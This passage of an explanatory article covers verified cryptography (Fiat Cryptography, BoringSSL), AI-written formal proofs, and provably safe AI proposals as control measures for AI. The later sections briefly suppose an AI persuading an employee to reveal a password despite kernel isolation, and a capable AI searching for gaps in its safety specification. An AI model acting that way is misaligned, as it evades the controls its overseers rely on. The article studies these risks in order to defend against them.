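Take *x* = 2¹⁰⁰ + 5. Its limbs are 5, 0 and 2¹⁵, because 2⁸⁵ × 2¹⁵ = 2¹⁰⁰. To square it, multiply every limb by every limb:

- 5 × 5 gives 25, which belongs in the lowest limb.
- 5 × 2¹⁵ occurs twice, giving 327,680 at weight 2⁸⁵, which belongs in the highest limb.
- 2¹⁵ × 2¹⁵ gives 2³⁰ at weight 2¹⁷⁰, which is beyond the highest limb. But 2¹⁷⁰ is 2¹²⁷ × 2⁴³, and 2¹²⁷ leaves remainder 1, so 2³⁰ moves to the middle limb, at weight 2⁴³.

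The result has limbs 25, 2³⁰ and 327,680. No step needed a division, or a number too large for the processor.

Erbsen and colleagues wrote the multiplication algorithm once, for any prime and any way of splitting numbers. It represents a number as a list of pairs, each a weight and a digit. The list (16, 5), (1, 15) stands for 16 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 95. To multiply two lists, the algorithm multiplies every pair in one by every pair in the other, weight by weight and digit by digit. A short proof by induction shows that this is always correct:

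for all lists *p* and *q*: value(multiply(*p*, *q*)) = value(*p*) × value(*q*)

A program that built such lists while a browser was running would be far too slow. So once someone has chosen a prime and a set of weights, Coq does every part of the calculation that doesn't depend on the digits in advance. This removes the lists and leaves a plain sequence of additions and multiplications, much like the code an expert would write. A verified compiler then works out the largest value each variable can take and picks a word size for it. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is just too big for 32 bits, so the compiler stores the sum in a 64-bit variable. The final step prints the program as C.

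The generated code has no branches that depend on secret data. Such branches might let an attacker who can measure running times learn something about the key. This protection holds only if the C compiler and the processor also keep timing independent of secret data, which the researchers assumed.

### Speed and use

Erbsen and colleagues timed the main Curve25519 operation on an Intel processor:

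| Implementation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Fastest handwritten assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat Cryptography with one extra optimisation | 152,195 |
| HACL*, verified C from another project | 154,982 |
| curve25519-donna, handwritten C | 168,502 |
| Fiat Cryptography, standard output | 174,637 |

The extra optimisation, which also has a proof, multiplies by 19 earlier, while the numbers are still small. The researchers cautioned that a minor change to the processor, compiler or source code could reorder the first four entries. On P-256, another common curve, results depended heavily on the compiler. The best version of the generated code took 1,143 cycles for one operation, compared with 1,151 for the best handwritten C, but the handwritten code was faster when compiled with clang. Handwritten assembly took about 550 cycles. Across about 80 primes, the generated code ran between 1.25 and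 10 times as fast as a general-purpose arithmetic library.

Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL adopted the code, which reached users in Chrome 64 for Curve25519 and Chrome 65 for P-256. BoringSSL's developers later generated another Curve25519 version without consulting the MIT group. They combined it with handwritten lookup tables, and the result was more than twice as fast as the code it replaced. They also generated a 32-bit version of P-256, which they had never thought worth writing by hand.

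The researchers estimated at the time that about half of all HTTPS connections opened by browsers used their code, since Chrome had about 60% of the market and 90% of its connections used one of the two curves. Later project slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, give the share as probably over 95%. Both figures are the developers' own and count connections that run the code at some point, mostly to agree on a key. Firefox also replaced its 32-bit Curve25519 code with Fiat Cryptography's, according to Mozilla's *Performance improvements via formally verified cryptography in Firefox*.

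The proof ends at the C code, so it does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler. When the researchers first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC had miscompiled it. A verified compiler would have removed this risk, but they judged that existing ones produced code that was too slow.

BoringSSL has since narrowed the gap for some routines, according to its notes on the code, *Fiat Cryptography*. It includes assembly from CryptOpt, a program that searches for fast instruction sequences, and a separate checker confirms that each result computes the same function as the original template. Other files are less closely tied to their proofs. The developers edited some of the generated C by hand to suit different platforms. The library's P-256 point operations are written in bedrock2, the language used for the networked light, but ship as C code that depends on an unverified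 platform file.

### Why one spread and the other did not

The light's theorem is far more complete, but Fiat Cryptography was much easier to adopt. BoringSSL could replace one arithmetic function with another without changing the rest of the library. Its developers did not have to change processors or verify anything themselves, and they gained speed as well as assurance. The specification was also unusually easy to accept. Steve Wilson had doubted that a system's stakeholders could review a specification written in logic, but few people disagree about what it means to multiply two integers. Most software has no ready-made specification like this, so Fiat Cryptography's success is weak evidence that verification would spread as easily elsewhere.

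The MIT group later combined the two lines of work. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a small server that runs without an operating system against one specification covering its machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. They reported that their productivity varied widely between tools and tasks. In *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction*, Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala reused the RISC-V definition and the bedrock2 compiler proof for a processor that lacks an instruction and runs a software routine in its place. This is some evidence that the parts of the light's proof are as reusable as the group intended.

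This kind of proof did not extend to a full operating system for several more years. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, on a model of RISC-V hardware that includes a disk and a serial port. The proof is about the kernel's machine code, so the compiler is not in the trusted base. One theorem specifies what a user's session at the command line may print. However, the proof goes down only to the instruction set, not to a processor design, so its trusted base includes the RISC-V model, which was not in the trusted base of the light's theorem.

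## The project as a precedent for provably safe AI

A controller for one light is much simpler than an AI system that writes software or advises doctors. Even so, advocates of mathematical guarantees for AI often begin their arguments with verified software like DeepSpec's, because it shows that such guarantees are possible for real computer systems. Two papers set out the main proposals.

### Proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

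Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from, say, treating a number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to AI chips, DNA synthesisers and drones, each of which would check a proof before acting. Even an AI far more intelligent than its users couldn't get a non-compliant program past the check, because it couldn't prove a false theorem.

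Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. Humans would control the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do most of the rest. They also expect that most of the powerful code people deploy will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. The networks would find the algorithms and write the code and proofs.

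Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a wider family of approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components, and the networked light's proof has a rough counterpart for each:

| Component | Role in guaranteed safe AI | Counterpart in the light's proof |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect the world | Kami's model of the hardware; any data may arrive from the network |
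| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The allowed sequences of reads and writes |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model | Coq's proof checker |

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. In the formal definition, the world model takes the current state and the AI's action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some probabilities are unknown. For example, engineers can estimate from records how often a sensor fails, but not how likely a particular pedestrian is to step into the road.

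The two kinds of proof differ most in their need for a world model. The theorem about the light holds whatever data arrives, so the MIT group didn't need to model who sends messages or why. But the theorem covers only the signals the processor exchanges with its devices. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Safety usually depends on outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

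### What the proposals cite

Neither paper bases its argument on DeepSpec. Tegmark and Omohundro use seL4 as their example of a verified operating system and say it took "gargantuan effort". Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite DeepSpec, seL4 or CompCert. Their sources on formal verification are textbooks and work by Sanjit Seshia, a co-author who studies the verification of AI systems.

Other advocates name particular systems. Atlas Computing, an organisation that promotes provable safety for AI, cites seL4, CompCert, Project Everest and HACMS. Project Everest produced verified software for secure web connections, including HACL*, one of the libraries that Erbsen's group timed against Fiat Cryptography. HACMS was a US military programme that used formal methods to protect vehicles from hacking. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay that argues for proving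 AI-written code correct, also uses CompCert as a precedent. Advocates therefore cite DeepSpec's components and similar work as precedents, but rarely name DeepSpec itself.

Jason Gross, a co-author of the Fiat Cryptography paper, provides a stronger connection. He founded the company Theorem with Rajashree Agrawal, according to Huge Magazine (2026). *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an issue of a newsletter for researchers in the field, announced the company's launch and described the founders as friends of the newsletter.

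Theorem's *lf-lean* project started from a DeepSpec textbook, *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of the *Software Foundations* series. AI translated all 1,276 of the book's statements from Rocq into Lean, another proof assistant, and verified the translation. This took about two person-days of human work, compared with Theorem's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. A textbook is a fairly easy test because its material is well known and clearly organised, but the saving is still large.

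Jeannette Wing, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, headed NSF's computing directorate from 2007 to 2010. This is a much weaker link, because it is to DeepSpec's funder rather than the project itself, and she left the post years before the award.

### The argument from precedent

Nobody in this literature sets out the argument from DeepSpec in full, but it would go roughly like this:

1. People have proved whole computer systems correct, in one case from the application down to the processor.
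2. Separately verified parts can be joined at their specifications, so a larger system doesn't require one enormous proof.
3. A small program can check any proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it.
4. The main remaining obstacle is the labour of writing proofs, and AI can supply it.
5. Therefore, developers could deploy only AI systems or outputs that come with a proof of safety.

DeepSpec is good evidence that whole systems can be proved correct if they are small. Its evidence on joining verified parts is more mixed. In his 2016 keynote, Pierce said the ultimate goal was to divide the work among components and so prove things about much larger systems than was then feasible. The MIT group joined its proofs for the light, where it controlled every layer. The Princeton and Yale groups had only partly connected their two systems by 2020.

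The claim that proofs are easy to check is the most secure. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python proof checker for Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder because it means searching an exponentially large space of possible texts. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

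### Whether AI can supply the labour

seL4 shows how large the obstacle used to be. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The work also continued long after the original proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. This means that an application cannot learn information from the rest of the system without authorisation. Proofcraft had finished the proof of functional correctness for the same architecture in 2024 and the proof of integrity in 2025.

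AI systems improved quickly at this kind of work. In mid-2025, the models tested on CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs in Lean, all struggled to produce fully verified code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the code as well as the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

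Less than a year later, the evidence came from software in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, with Gross among the authors, in which the model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belonged to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that bombards software with automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each such test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library. The researchers turned the expected result of the test into a theorem about the compiled program:

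for every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

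These theorems are much narrower than seL4's. A library that reads dates could turn every date into 1 January 1970 and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs cover 239 entry points, not every way of using the libraries. They assume a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux and RISC-V behave. Attempts to prove some targets failed, and Anthropic published the specifications for those targets so that others could try. Comparing "a few weeks" directly with "20 person-years" would therefore be misleading, even though the speed is remarkable.

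AI has proved richer properties too. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the published standard. AI agents also wrote the 2026 proof of xv6, which covers a whole teaching kernel. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

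For ordinary software, then, AI has largely removed the labour obstacle, but someone still has to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read because Lean checks them. But they rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. For comparison, the system-call specification and hardware description of Yale's mC2 kernel came to about 1,400 lines. Humans guided the agent that wrote the Signal specifications, and the proving agents had to prove exactly the specifications that humans had approved.

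*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI model to formalise a software library in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the formal model and specification that the AI wrote. Their company sells formal verification, so it benefits if expert judgement remains necessary. Still, DeepSpec's experience supports them, since the errors Breitner's group found in the Haskell library were in its specifications, not its code.

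### The software around an AI

DeepSpec's methods apply most directly to the ordinary software that an AI system depends on. A developer might verify the login system that protects a model's weights, the kernel that confines the model's programs, or the controller of a DNA synthesiser. Dalrymple and colleagues list several such goals as relatively easy to achieve, including machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

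This work has value even if nobody ever proves anything about a neural network. For example, a kernel with seL4's isolation property would stop a model's program from reading files it has no permission to read, however capable the model is. But the kernel would not control what the model writes in messages it is allowed to send, so a message could persuade an employee to hand over a password even though every theorem about the kernel still holds.

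Even these specifications need care. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a formal specification must define access, and it is only as good as its model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the physical hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover this. The proposed answer is to extend verification to the physics of the chips and to add sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with the device. DeepSpec never went this far, since even the light's proof assumed the correctness of the tools that turned its processor design into a circuit.

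A developer can also leave the AI unverified and check each thing it produces. If a model writes a sorting routine and a proof that the routine meets its specification, the user needs to trust the specification and the proof checker but not the model. The recent software proofs work this way, and this part of the proposals has the best evidence behind it. The approach suits outputs such as code, where someone can define a correct result precisely, but is much harder to apply to medical advice or a business plan.

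### The AI's own behaviour

Proving how a neural network behaves is a different problem because DeepSpec's approach relied on joining components at formal specifications, and many AI components have none. Dalrymple and colleagues write that "we need to do compositional verification without compositional specifications!" For example, a self-driving car may use a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can write down in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a proof about the braking software has no precise specification of the detector to rely on.

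They suggest specifying the whole system instead. The specification can state that the car must not hit anyone without defining correct detection, and software can then infer what each component has to do. This is reasonable, but it moves the difficulty into the world model, which must now describe how real pedestrians appear to the camera. In DeepSpec's terms, the detector's specification is no longer two-sided, because no one can prove that the network meets it.

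Tegmark proposes instead to extract what the network has learned into ordinary code that AI can verify, and not to deploy the network at all. This is clearly possible for an algorithm such as sorting. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to extract a larger fraction of their knowledge, which might make very powerful AI easier to control. If he is right, DeepSpec becomes a much closer precedent. But much of what makes current AI useful, such as judging tone or recognising a face, has no known form as a short program with a clear specification.

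### Objections about the world model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about mathematical models, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to get strong guarantees about an AI's effects on it. Steve Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected both much more powerful adversaries and much more mathematically capable AI within a decade. AI did become much more capable at mathematics, in less than a decade. However, getting better at proving theorems doesn't automatically give an AI a better model of the world.

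Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. Then:

probability of staying safe for *n* steps ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate ε of one in a million per step, a system that takes 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability drops to about 37%. The guarantee is still valid, but it is useful only if the model is extremely reliable, and someone has to justify the value of ε without a proof.

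They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible, since the AI would need one. This argument is weaker than it looks because an AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take. The AI's model may also be encoded in a neural network that no human can inspect.

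The best reply from proponents of provably safe AI is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and DeepSpec did the same for its trusted base. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The light's proof used the same method for hardware, since it had to hold for any value the Ethernet card might return. But a cautiously broad list can make useful guarantees impossible. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, no proof can guarantee that a car will avoid a collision, even when it is parked.

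### Objections about the specification

It is also unclear what a safety specification for a general-purpose AI would say. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a formal definition of harm. It gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. Roughly, an event causes harm if both of these hold:

- the outcome it causes has a utility below the default;
- some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

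Suppose an AI recommends a treatment that leads to an outcome scored at 0.5 for the patient, when another treatment would have led to 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4. The logic is precise, but the answer depends on a default that someone has to choose, and on a causal model that can predict how the other treatment would have turned out. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

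If an approximate specification relies on a measure that usually correlates with harm, that correlation may break down once a capable system optimises the measure, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. DeepSpec's equivalent was the sorting routine that returns an empty list, which satisfies a specification requiring only that the output be sorted. Unlike a sorting routine, a capable AI might search for such gaps in its specification.

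The proponents answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't specific to theirs. They also expect AI to help, for example by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two of them conflict. DeepSpec supports this last idea, because Breitner's group found the faulty validity checker by comparing independent descriptions. But the group could tell which description was wrong because everyone agrees on what a set is, whereas people may disagree about which of two conflicting definitions of harm is right.

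### DeepSpec and ARIA as funding models

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most ambitious attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, the Safeguarded AI programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA has committed £59 million to the programme over three to five years, according to EA Crux Project, an online reference on AI risk. This is roughly seven times DeepSpec's $10 million.

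NSF funded four university groups that already had working tools and wanted to connect them, whereas ARIA's programme started from an architecture whose parts mostly did not exist yet. ARIA's programme also needs world models and safety specifications as well as proofs. If separate teams build these parts, DeepSpec's experience suggests that they should agree on shared definitions early, since mismatched definitions delayed connecting Princeton's and Yale's proofs. AI can now do much of the work of reconciling definitions, but the teams would still have to decide which one is right.
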